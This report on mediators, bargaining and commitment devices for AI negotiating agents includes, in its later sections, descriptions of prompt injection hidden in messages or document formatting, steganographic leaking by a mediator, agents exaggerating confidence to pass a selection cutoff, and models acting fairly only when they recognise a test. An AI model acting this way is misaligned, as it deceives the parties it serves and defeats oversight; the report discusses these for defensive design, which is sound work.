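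Ordinary agreements often fail because each side expects to win. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give the example of two players who could toss a coin to decide who swerves in Chicken. If each is confident that the other will swerve, each expects to do worse by accepting the coin toss. A player who isn't confident may still claim to be, because admitting doubt would weaken their position.

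Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is a token game. The players first commit to real actions and payments for every possible result of the game. Each player then writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time.

| Choices | Payoffs in the real game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **A dares, B swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
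| **A swerves, B dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra payoffs come from another action B has in the real game, conceding, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose it without a payment. If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve" in the token game, B concedes in the real game and A pays B 3, so A ends up with 5 and B with 3. If both write "dare", they crash in the real game with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each an average of −2.

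The token game turns every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as in the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore expect them to play the same way, and no result leaves either player worse off than the same result would have in the original game. The players can't agree to make crashes harmless, because both would then have more reason to dare.

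The agents could also replace a real conflict with a simulated one. They bargain as they otherwise would, but if the talks fail, they honour the result of a simulated war. The first section's lottery over a disputed territory works similarly.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal makes threats less harmful by giving them a different target. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a business owner whose rival threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertising unless the owner leaves the local market. The owner instructs their AI agent to care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 of its own money as about preventing the advertising. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the owner loses nothing.

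If the agent treats both threats alike, the rival has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal, so the rival gains a little by threatening it instead. The rival also has to believe that the agent really cares about this goal, and has good reason to doubt it, since few people would mind if a rival burned its own money.

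Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. Simply explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning and a three-step method worked much better. The three-step method used separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat, and respond to the translation, with the original threat left out of the last prompt.

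The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. The researchers checked, for example, whether models tried to stop people from burning money when nobody had made a threat. A model using the three-step method should respond normally to anything it doesn't classify as a threat against the surrogate goal, but fine-tuning and prompting sometimes changed behaviour in other situations.

The fine-tuned model was GPT-3.5, so newer models may find the task easier. The tests showed that an agent can behave as if it has a surrogate goal, but they did not test whether a rival would believe the agent has that goal and change its threats.

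### When agents would choose these improvements

An agent may reject an improvement that would benefit everyone, for fear that others will bargain harder once they know a clash will be less damaging. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) worked out conditions under which agents would accept such an improvement. In their model, as in program equilibrium, the players submit programs that can read each other.

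In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 gives the first principal a payoff of 3 and the second a payoff of 1, and slot 2 reverses these payoffs. In slot 3, both get 1, and if the assistants don't agree, both get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way, and then no meeting takes place.

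A renegotiation program starts with the player's original strategy and works out what would happen. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they switch to it. The two assistants could still insist on slots 1 and 2, then fall back to slot 3 when their demands clash.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents lose nothing by using such a program if they are certain that others won't punish them for it. Not punishing means that if the programs don't agree on an improvement, the other program responds as it would have to the original strategy. If they do agree, neither agent is worse off than before.

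The agents may still propose different improvements and so recreate the original dispute. To avoid this, each program can announce a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. If we also assume that nobody punishes an agent for enlarging its set in a particular way, each player can provably secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome.

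In the Boomerang example, the efficient outcomes are the two in which one driver dares and the other swerves, so each driver is guaranteed at least −20. Two agents that had both locked in "dare" could therefore fall back to both swerving and each get −20 instead of −100. The guarantee is much weaker when agents divide a pie. Giving everything to one side is efficient, so the other side's guaranteed minimum is zero. The guarantee still prevents a war that would leave both sides with negative payoffs.

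The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda lists several gaps in these results. The proofs assume that agents commit independently, but real agents may try to influence each other by announcing commitments first. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, though the researchers still need to check this. The assumption about punishment may also fail if agents react to crude information, such as whether an opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all. The 2024 method also needs revising because it offers its fallback too freely, which gives opponents little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively.

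Another open question is how to stop agents from raising their demands in advance because they expect a clash to do less damage. One possible test is whether an agent would make the same demand if its opponent refused the improvement. A stricter test is whether it would have made the same demand if it had known about the refusal beforehand. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have chosen 50% had it known no fallback was available, passes the first test and fails the second. Nobody has yet established which test opponents would insist on.

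Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment, because an agent that sets its demands first has no stake in the harmless threats it will face later. Developers could accidentally rule out surrogate goals, for instance by strictly banning an AI from changing its own values. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives such as surrogate goals.

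### Where a mediator would help

Some safe Pareto improvements don't need a mediator. A principal can give its agent a surrogate goal without asking anyone, provided others can verify it. Two agents that can read each other's programs can also renegotiate by themselves.

A third party is useful when agents can't or don't want to read each other's programs. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a future AI by submitting their programs simultaneously to a central server. One demands 50% of the influence, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Under both programs, if the demands clash, the agents accept a struggle for control without the device. The outcome is still a conflict, but a far less destructive one. A mediator could do the server's job without showing either program to the other side. It could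 also run a simulated war, hold the payments in a token game, or recommend one fallback when several would work.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an outsider a more unusual role. Take the game of Chicken above, but without B's option to concede. Every outcome except a crash has a total payoff of 6, so payments between the players can't improve all the results. The players can instead sell an outsider a security that pays 24 if both write "dare" and nothing otherwise.

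Both players actually swerve whatever they write, so the cars never collide and each player gets 3. If both wrote "dare", each pays the outsider 12 and ends up with −9, just as in a real crash. If only one wrote "dare", the other pays 2 to the one who did, which gives the usual 5 and 1. An outsider who expects each player to write "dare" one time in six values the security at 24 × 1/36, or 2/3. If the outsider pays 2/3 for it, each player gains 1/3 regardless of the result.

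The players mustn't learn the price before they choose, because it would reveal how the outside buyer expects them to play. A neutral party therefore has to hold the money in escrow. The buyer profits when both players write "dare", so it must have no influence over them, and a mediator that advises them should never buy the security.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also measured how often their methods work on random two-player games, using 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting players make payments in token games greatly increased how often a safe improvement existed and how much players gained from it. But it made choosing between improvements harder, because payments could shift the gains from one player to the other. A mediator that recommends a particular improvement would be most useful in these cases.

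A third party may also be able to choose the rules before the agents meet. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers a third party who cares about the result and must decide which of two games Alice and Bob will play. Sometimes one game is better for both players however they settle on an equilibrium, so the third party can choose it without predicting what they will do. A platform that sets the rules for AI negotiations is in a similar position.

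A mediator may not have to inspect the agents' programs in advance. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards. With such commitments, the mediator could hold a deposit from each agent and return it after verifying that the agent had kept its commitment.

### Agents that commit before the mediator arrives

A mediator can delay only the commitments that agents bring to it. Kokotajlo argues that an agent can enter the race as soon as it starts to think about future opponents, which could be during training. The agent might arrive at the negotiation already committed to a demand and to refusing any waiting period. A timestamp would then record when the agent announced its commitments rather than when it made them.

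Principals could instruct their agents to ignore any commitment made outside the shared system. This would discourage agents that still have a choice, because a commitment gains nothing if the other side won't yield to it. It wouldn't help against an agent that had already bound itself, since ignoring a real commitment leads to the crash. If principals make an exception for such agents, they reward early commitment again, which is the flaw that *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* identifies.

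Safe Pareto improvements are less vulnerable to this problem. An agent that has irrevocably committed to demanding 60% can still agree to a less destructive fallback if the demand fails, unless its commitment rules that out. Persuading developers to leave room for a fallback should be easier than persuading them to avoid commitments altogether, because a fallback doesn't require agents to lower their demands.

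Agents might also race to choose the mediator, since its rules can favour some agents over others. A rule that gives priority to the earliest commitment, for example, favours fast agents. Each agent could bind itself to accept only the mediator it prefers. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that mediators may also act strategically, which gives the parties another reason to compete over the choice.

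A large group can choose a design by voting, as the traders did in Ng and Shen's barter market. Those traders had similar interests, since any of them might need protection from a cheat. Two rivals who each approve only their own design will tie, and they need to accept a random draw or find a design both can tolerate.

Agents are more likely to accept a draw before they know which of them the rules will favour. The Boomerang proposal recommends early adoption because an agent that already has an advantage in making ruthless commitments would have little reason to accept a waiting period.

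## Whether a machine mediator can be trusted and impartial

Two rivals will accept the same mediator only if neither expects it to favour the other. Human mediators can't guarantee this because they have interests of their own and may leak what they hear in confidence. They also find it hard to quit talks, although the threat of quitting keeps weak parties honest. Even when human mediators tell the truth, the parties may not believe them.

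### Why the parties may not believe a neutral mediator

Impartiality is the usual explanation for why parties trust a mediator. The political scientist Oran Young argued in 1967 that a third party is useful only if the parties see it as having nothing to gain from helping either side. Kydd (2002), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued almost the opposite about a mediator that has its own information about the parties, for example from an intelligence service, and must decide what to pass on.

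In an example with Kydd's numbers, A and B dispute a pie of size 1, of which A holds 0.6. A has a 40% chance of winning a war and would lose 0.3 by fighting, whether or not it wins. Only B knows how much it would lose by fighting, and the amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.7. If it is below 0.2, B would rather fight than leave A with 0.6. A can offer to keep less, but with no further information it does best to concede nothing, which leaves a 28.6% risk of war.

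Suppose a mediator has evidence about whether B's cost is above or below 0.2, and the evidence is right 60% of the time. If the mediator reports that the evidence points to a low cost and A believes the report, A does best to keep only 0.52. If the mediator reports that it points to a high cost, A still concedes nothing. An honest mediator that A believes therefore cuts the risk of war to 21.4%.

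But a mediator that wants only peace has a reason to lie. When its evidence points to a high cost, an honest report leaves a 21% risk of war, while a false warning that B is ready to fight would reduce the risk to 12% if A believed it, so the mediator would give the warning every time. A can work this out, so it ignores the warning, and the risk stays at 28.6%.

A will believe the mediator only if the mediator wants A to do well. If war harms the mediator as much as it harms A, the mediator has to care about A's share at least 47% as much as A does. If it cares more than about 138% as much as A does, it would urge A to take risks that A would rather avoid.

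Kydd illustrates this with two wars. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and the Argentine leaders didn't believe him. Russia was known to favour Serbia, and in 1999 its envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, persuaded Serbia's leader to accept a deal over Kosovo. Two cases are weak evidence, and the weeks of NATO bombing before the Kosovo deal may have mattered more than the choice of envoy.

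NATO had reason to accept a mediator that favoured Serbia, because only such a mediator could convince Serbia that NATO was serious. Even a party that is bluffing may accept a mediator biased against it, provided everyone takes a refusal as a sign of weakness. If they take it as a sign of strength instead, the bluffing party no longer has this reason to accept, because any party could look tough by refusing.

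*Biased Mediation* uses a different model and reaches a milder conclusion. When the parties have a lot of private information, they accept a biased mediator if the bias isn't too strong. That mediator can promote peace as well as an unbiased one, so bias may be tolerable without being necessary.

A mediator can do harm even when A believes it. If B's cost of fighting were at most 0.3, A would concede enough to rule out war without a mediator. A truthful report that B probably won't fight would then encourage A to ask for more, and the overall risk of war would rise from zero to 3.3%.

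### What changes when the mediator is software

Kydd's mediator lacks credibility because it chooses what to report after seeing the evidence. Software can instead follow a rule its developer published beforehand. In the example, a peacemaker choosing a rule in advance would choose honesty, because an honest report that A believes prevents more wars than a warning that A ignores. A program that passes on its evidence unchanged therefore doesn't need to be biased to be believed. The parties still have to check that nobody has tampered with the evidence and that the published program is the one running, which trusted hardware can help verify.

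The parties can also test a program far more thoroughly than they can test a person. They can give it the same dispute twice, swapping the two sides' names and positions the second time, and check whether the proposal swaps too. Small biases take many tests to find. If a mediator sides with A in 57% of evenly balanced disputes instead of 50%, the parties need about 400 disputes to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A program can hear that many practice cases in an afternoon, which would be impractical for a human mediator.

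Testing also helps a party that wants to cheat, because the party can run the mediator privately and look for the reports that get it the best terms. A mediator that follows a rule under which honesty is each side's best choice can withstand this, but one that relies on a language model's judgement may not.

Confidentiality is easier to arrange with a machine mediator than with a human one, because an operator can erase a program's memory. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a research plan from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), proposes contracts that specify what an agent may retain and for how long, with cryptographic proof that it has complied. The plan gives the example of company takeovers, where firms are reluctant to share sensitive data because they fear what the other side will keep.

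Erasing the mediator's memory afterwards doesn't stop it from leaking secrets during the talks. ARIA's plan also covers steganography, which means hiding one message inside another. A language model could use it to pass a secret to one side through its choice of words. The simplest protection is to restrict what the mediator can send. In the dispute over the pie, each party needs to receive only one of four messages: an offer of 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, or notice that the mediator has quit. A choice among four messages can carry at most two bits of information, however capable the model is.

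Finally, ordinary code can carry out the promise to quit, as described earlier. Software removes much of what makes human mediators hard to trust, but it creates new problems.

### The developer's interests

Even if a mediator has no interests, its developer does. A company that sells both negotiating agents and mediators would gain if its own customers got slightly better deals. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) point out that much research on cooperation between AI agents assumes a trusted central mediator. They cite the antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions as a warning, because Google faced it despite having a long-term reputation to protect.

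They also describe how a mediator could profit from bribes. If an agent has a mediator vouch for its internal parameters instead of showing them to the others, it could pay the mediator to vouch for false ones. The mediator would run little risk, because no single agent would have evidence of the cheating. A mediator can also steer the agents towards whichever equilibrium it prefers, and as the section on recommendations showed, the agents may do best to obey even when that equilibrium is unfair.

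Lawyers have debated whether a legal duty could prevent this. Yang and Nyarko summarise an objection by Lina Khan and David Pozen that a for-profit platform can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Andrew Tuch replies that the law already regulates many people who owe duties to several parties. Yang and Nyarko think the objection is weaker against their own mediator, which served two people in a single sale and made no money from their information. The objection would apply in full to a company that mediated millions of deals between agents it had also sold.

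### A mediator built on one party's model

A mediator may favour one side even if nobody intended it to. Many agents run on a few families of language models, so a mediator will often use the same model as one of the parties, and language models tend to rate text like their own more highly.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen favour their own answers. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. This separates favouritism from quality, since a model that writes better answers will also get better ranks from the others.

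All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places in a ranking of eight. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, and its bias was only 0.97 places. The comparison is only between models because the doctors' review of the answers was incomplete.

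Hiding names from the judges did not reduce the bias, and revealing them lowered it slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria left the bias about the same, at 1.26 places. In longer conversations with simulated patients, it was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

A mediator and an agent might be different models from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favor their own family, using four older open-weight families and judges that never saw their own answers. When two answers competed, judges from a family supported its answer 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. Familiarity seems to explain much of this. Judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable per word, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

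Self-preference bias varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *UDA* (2025), some models overrated their own answers by as much as 90% relative to other judges, and others underrated theirs by up to 38%. A designer therefore has to measure each model's bias instead of applying a standard correction.

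In all of these studies, models judged answers rather than mediating disputes. The risk is probably greatest when a mediator reads each side's arguments and decides which are more reasonable, because an agent from the mediator's own model family will tend to argue in a style familiar to the mediator. It should be much lower when the agents submit numbers and ordinary code applies the rule.

Parties that need a language model to read their arguments could choose one from a third family, but even that may not be neutral. Awuni and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues in which judges favoured models that behaved like them, whatever their family. The parties could instead use a panel with one judge from each of their families, but the biases wouldn't fully cancel if one were larger. In Awuni and colleagues' tests, Gemma's bias was more than twice Llama's. The choice of panel also changed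 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that represented the families equally. It would be sensible for a separate model to rewrite both sides' arguments in the same style first, though that model could introduce its own bias.

### Manipulation through the parties' messages

A mediator has to read the parties' messages, so each party has a chance to influence it. The crudest method is prompt injection, in which a party hides instructions to the model in its message. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to write a statement reflecting five people's views on Scottish independence. Instead of giving an opinion, one participant told the model to override its programming and explain why leaving the UK was beneficial. Such attacks can amplify one view, erase another or change the subject.

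Instructions planted in a document may be invisible to a human reader. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes attackers hiding them in formatting, blank spaces or unusual characters. Its proposed defence converts every application to a standard form before the model processes it, and counts any attempted injection as part of the evaluation. A mediator could do the same, and an agent would have less reason to try an injection if a failed attempt counted against it. But the mediator should check where a document came from, since a party might plant instructions in a file that its opponent will later submit.

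An agent might also manipulate a mediator without hidden instructions, by padding its case. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length went with an improvement of 1.31 places. The order of the answers can matter too. Awuni and colleagues' judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the two answers were swapped. These were older models, and a mediator can easily guard against the problem by considering every dispute in both orders and treating a reversal as a tie.

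Recent experiments suggest that agents will also exaggerate when it benefits them. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language-model agents reported their confidence in answers they had already given. When the system selected the most confident agents, their average reported confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of the agents that could push themselves over the cutoff did so. The researchers then added a reward for accuracy, which penalised agents according to the squared difference between their confidence and the truth. The increase fell to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. An agent just below the cutoff can cross it with a small exaggeration, which this reward penalises only slightly.

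Rules that remove the benefit of lying work better. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that reported their preferences to systems that assign partners. The agents mostly told the truth under the two rules that made honesty the best choice. Under a rule that rewarded lying, some misreported their preferences and got better partners at others' expense. Under a more complicated rule, many of the agents that tried to gain by lying failed. These results are encouraging for the rules in earlier sections that make honesty the best choice, at least when agents can understand them.

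### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell when someone is testing them. A mediator could therefore treat both sides equally in 400 practice disputes and still favour one of them in a real dispute. This could happen without a secret plan, because training that rewards fair behaviour in obvious tests might teach the model to be more careful when a case looks like a test.

The operator could reduce the problem by testing the mediator during real disputes. It could run two copies in every session, one with the parties' names and positions exchanged, and release a proposal only if the two agree. Both copies would be working on a real case, so neither would have any sign that it was the test. This would catch a bias towards a name or a position, but not a preference for one side's writing style, because the style stays with the argument when the names change. The rewritten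 arguments described above would help with that.

### Replacing the mediator with messages

The parties may be able to avoid having to trust a mediator by doing its work themselves. Each party splits its private report into pieces, called shares, and gives one to every party. They then calculate the result from the shares without seeing one another's reports.

Suppose A's secret number is 5. A draws a straight line that has height 5 at position 0 and rises by 3 at each step. A gives the heights at positions 1 to 4, which are 8, 11, 14 and 17, to four different participants. A line through one point can have any starting height, so a single participant learns nothing useful, but any two can draw the line and recover the 5. If B shares the number 2 in the same way, with a line that falls by 1 at each step, its shares are 1, 0, −1 and −2. Each participant adds its two shares, giving 9, 11, 13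 and 15. These lie on a line that starts at 7, the sum of the two secrets, so the group has added them without learning either. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which the size of a share reveals nothing about the secret, and can carry out any calculation a mediator could.

It takes at least four participants to identify one that lies about its share. With four, the other three participants' points still fall on a line, and the false point does not. With only three, nobody can tell who lied, because any two points fit some line.

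In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2008) worked out exactly when messages can replace a mediator. In their results, n is the number of parties, k is the number who might collude for their own gain, and t is the number who have unknown aims and might do anything. The last two columns of the table give the smallest n that meets each condition.

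| What the parties have | Condition | One party might cheat (k = 1, t = 0) | One might cheat and one might do anything (k = 1, t = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private messages only** | n > 3k + 3t | 4 | 7 |
| **A punishment for cheating, and known payoffs** | n > 2k + 3t | 3 | 6 |
| **Messages that provably reach everyone** | n > 2k + 2t | 3 | 5 |
| **Cryptography** | n > k + 3t | 2 | 5 |
| **Cryptography and a trusted register of keys** | n > k + t | 2 | 3 |

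In the first two cases, the parties can reproduce the mediator's results exactly. In the other three, a party may gain slightly by cheating, though the other parties can make this gain as small as they like. Below each threshold, there is at least one game in which messages can't replace the mediator, but they may work in other games.

Messages over a network can arrive late, which makes the problem harder because the other parties can't tell a slow party from one that refuses to take part. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) extended the method to this case, where it works whenever n > 4(k + t). *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proved that no method can do better in general, so guarding against one cheat takes five parties instead of four. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023)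 showed that n > 3k is enough even under a stricter standard, in which the parties must also respond sensibly after someone departs from the plan.

Most disputes have two parties, which is the hard case. No third party can spot a false share, so the two need cryptography. They also have to exchange the final pieces of the result in some order, and whoever receives a piece first can stop before sending their own, leaving the other without the result.

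One solution is to run many rounds, only one of which contains the real result, without letting either party know which it is. A party that stops early will probably have picked a false round and ended the talks without gaining anything. To deter a party that would gain 50 times as much by stopping at the real round as it would lose by stopping at a false one, each round can have at most a 1 in 51 chance of being real, so the process takes at least 51 rounds on average. Abraham and colleagues prove that with two parties, the expected time must depend on the payoffs. If the parties also have no way to punish cheating, it must depend on how small they want the possible gain from cheating to be.

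Software can exchange messages quickly, so 51 rounds are manageable. In the dispute over the pie, two agents should in principle be able to run the mediator's rule this way and come close to its 12.5% risk of war. The 20% risk in direct talks applies to ordinary messages, which don't let the agents use one party's report while hiding it from the other.

The two sides could also recruit two outside agents from different providers as helpers. This would give them the four participants needed to guard against one cheat, and no helper would see a whole report. But if one side might bribe a helper, the number of possible cheats, k, rises to 2 and the group needs seven members.

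The theorems also assume that everyone knows who the parties are, which is harder to ensure when the parties are AI agents. Under the first condition in the table, ten parties can withstand three colluders but not four, and one company could easily run four agents under different names. Sun and colleagues warn that identity checks work less well for software than for people. A register of keys helps, but as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, the parties then have to trust the register instead of the mediator.

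### Blockchains and their operators

The parties also need something to carry out the result. A blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, can run a program that holds the parties' money and releases it under agreed conditions. In a project described in ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro and colleagues showed that language-model agents that don't trust each other can negotiate a contract, write it as this kind of program and use it to enforce the deal.

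An operator decides which transactions go into each new block of a large blockchain and in what order, even though no single company controls the blockchain. Sun and colleagues treat this operator as a mediator that can act in its own interest. Suppose an agent submits an order to buy 100 units at up to $10.50 each while sellers are asking $10. The operator can see the order before it takes effect, so it can buy the 100 units first at $10, sell them to the agent at $10.50 and keep $50. The profit an operator can make this way is called maximal extractable value.

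An auction gives its operator a similar opportunity to cheat. If the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and the bids are 26 and 20, the winner should pay 20. An operator that sees both bids and shares in the proceeds can add a false bid of 25.90. The winner then overpays by 5.90, even though the program follows its rule correctly.

This is the strongest real-world evidence about how automated commitments hold up against people and programs trying to exploit them. Sun and colleagues estimate that between several million and billions of dollars are at stake, and mention a $20 million loss caused by someone exploiting a weakness in a commitment. Sealing the orders until their sequence is fixed would prevent both tricks above, but an operator could still leave an order out. A blockchain also can't verify the facts people enter, so a party could misreport its costs here just as it could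 to a human mediator.

### Scaling Trust

ARIA appears to be running the largest public effort to let agents manage without a trusted mediator. Its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million programme to let agents make contracts with each other securely and "without intermediaries", using cryptography and secure hardware. At present, two people's agents would probably have to deal through a shared platform that sets the rules, charges the fees and sees everything. ARIA wants to avoid concentrating so much control in one place.

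The programme pays for open-source tools and for basic research, including three research centres. The tools would find out what a user wants to protect, negotiate shared rules with another agent, choose or design a secure procedure, and report back in a form the user can verify. ARIA considers secure hardware ready for low-stakes deals. It prefers cryptography for high-stakes deals, since cryptography gives stronger guarantees, but it is often still too slow.

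According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* web page, there will also be a public test in which AI agents run organisations in a small physical economy in the UK, where they will trade, make payments and operate machines. Some teams will compete to run the most successful organisation, and others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA originally planned to start the test in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects it to start in early 2027.

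The February 2026 version of the research plan dropped game theory for AI agents as a main research area and put more emphasis on agents that design their own security procedures. That could leave an important gap, because secure tools can ensure that a contract runs as written without giving either side a reason to be honest about what it wants. The plan also leaves open whether two agents can safely negotiate in ordinary language, or whether someone should restrict what they can say.

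## Effects on agents before the talks and on outsiders

If agents and their principals expect a mediator to make any conflict less damaging, they may prepare for conflict more aggressively, just as they may demand more when a safe Pareto improvement reduces the damage from a clash. Political scientists have the same worry about peacemaking. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence from Kuperman that some weaker groups started conflicts with dominant opponents because they expected humanitarian intervention.

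### Arming before the talks

Meirowitz and colleagues add an earlier stage to the dispute over a pie. Each party first decides, in secret, whether to arm, which costs k and makes it strong. Arming is worthwhile if a strong party's expected payoff exceeds a weak party's by more than k. As more parties arm, a strong party is more likely to meet another strong one, so arming becomes less attractive. The share of parties that arm settles where the gap between the two expected payoffs equals k.

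In the earlier example, war destroys 30% of the pie and a strong party always beats a weak one. Without talks, strong parties demand 0.7, weak parties give way, and two strong parties always fight. If half of all parties are strong, a strong party expects 0.525 and a weak one 0.4. The gap of 0.125 is slightly less than the cost of arming, assumed here to be 0.13, so slightly fewer than half will arm.

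The best direct talks let some pairs of strong parties avoid war. This raises a strong party's payoff to 0.54 and leaves a weak party's unchanged, so the gap between the two grows to 0.14 and more parties arm. War with another strong party was the only punishment for arming, and the talks make it less likely.

The optimal mediator also prevents some of these wars, but only weak parties benefit. A strong party still expects 0.525, while a weak one now expects 0.4375. The gap shrinks to 0.0875, and fewer parties arm.

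The table shows the outcome of each case, calculated with Meirowitz and colleagues' formulas. The results for direct talks are based on the assumption that two strong parties reach a settlement one time in ten.

| | Parties that arm | Disputes that end in war | Average payoff after the cost of arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No talks** | 47% | 22% | 0.407 |
| **Direct talks** | 52% | 24% | 0.396 |
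| **Optimal mediator** | 43% | 16% | 0.421 |

Direct talks prevent a tenth of the wars between strong parties, but the extra arming causes more wars than the talks prevent. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that this happens whenever direct talks would make peace more likely if the parties' strengths were fixed, provided that war isn't too destructive and the cost of arming is within a certain range. They also prove that a mediator concerned only with the current dispute discourages arming just as effectively as one designed to do so. No scheme without outside money or its own information could do better, because a strong party can always fight rather than accept less than its payoff from war.

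The range of costs is narrow, from about 0.114 to 0.14 in this example. The mediator must also be able to quit, although the result still holds if there is a small chance that it can't or that the parties resume talks without it.

The mediator's effect also depends on how the parties behave. In the worse equilibrium from the section on laboratory tests, strong parties reject every equal split. If half of all parties are strong, a weak party's payoff then falls to about 0.34 and the gap rises to 0.18, so the same mediator would encourage arming more than direct talks do.

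There is little real-world evidence. In a draft of their paper, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2016) compared government armies in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2003. The armies averaged 273,901 troops where the sides only negotiated directly and 124,277 where they used a mediator. This fits the theory, but governments with large armies may be more likely to refuse mediators.

### What arming could mean for AI agents

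None of this research involved AI agents, so applying it to them requires inference. The closest equivalent to an army is probably computing power that would help a principal win if the talks failed, for example by preparing a stronger lawsuit or taking customers from a rival. Like an army, it costs money, the other side may not see it, and it improves one side's prospects by worsening the other's.

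More computing power can also make an agent a better negotiator. In Project Deal, Anthropic secretly varied which model represented each person in parallel versions of its market. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as a seller than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model they had. A mediator that set prices by a fixed rule would remove much of this advantage, so people would have less reason to pay for the better model. Agents would still have an incentive to invest in winning a conflict if the talks fail.

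Principals can also improve their outside options, meaning what they would get without a deal. Suppose the seller in the failed sale at the start of this report, who had a cost of 22.4, finds another buyer willing to pay 24. A mediator using the Nash bargaining solution would now propose 25.3 instead of 24.5. The seller therefore gains from spending up to 0.8 to find the other buyer, even if it never sells to them. Keeping the outside option hidden wouldn't remove this incentive, because the seller wants the mediator to know about it.

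Giving an agent aggressive instructions is the easiest way to arm, since a principal only has to write them. In Project Deal, such instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Training an agent to hold out may have more effect, judging by the fine-tuned model in the first section. If some form of arming is effective and takes very little effort, the theory predicts bad outcomes without a mediator. In the 2016 draft by Meirowitz and colleagues, when arming takes very few resources, all parties arm and then fight if there is no mediator, whereas with optimal mediation no more than 57% would arm in the example above.

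### Who would accept a mediator

Before they arm, both parties in the example should want the mediator, because each expects 0.421 with it and 0.396 with direct talks. Once a party is strong, it does better in direct talks, so it may refuse the mediator. A party that benefits from secrecy has a similar reason to refuse. For example, if a company's agent is getting better prices than its customers realise, the company gains nothing from a mediator that would even out the terms.

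This suggests signing up to mediation before anyone knows who will be strong. Forethought's essay *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) calculates how much the parties could lose by waiting. Suppose the US and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive lead. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both value each tenfold increase in resources equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble. That leaves 9,800 units, or 98% of the total, as the gain from a deal.

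If one side's chance rises to 90%, that side will accept no less than 3,981 units and the gain falls to 60%. At 99%, the gain is 9%. Nobody knows in advance which way the odds will move, but on average the gain shrinks when they move.

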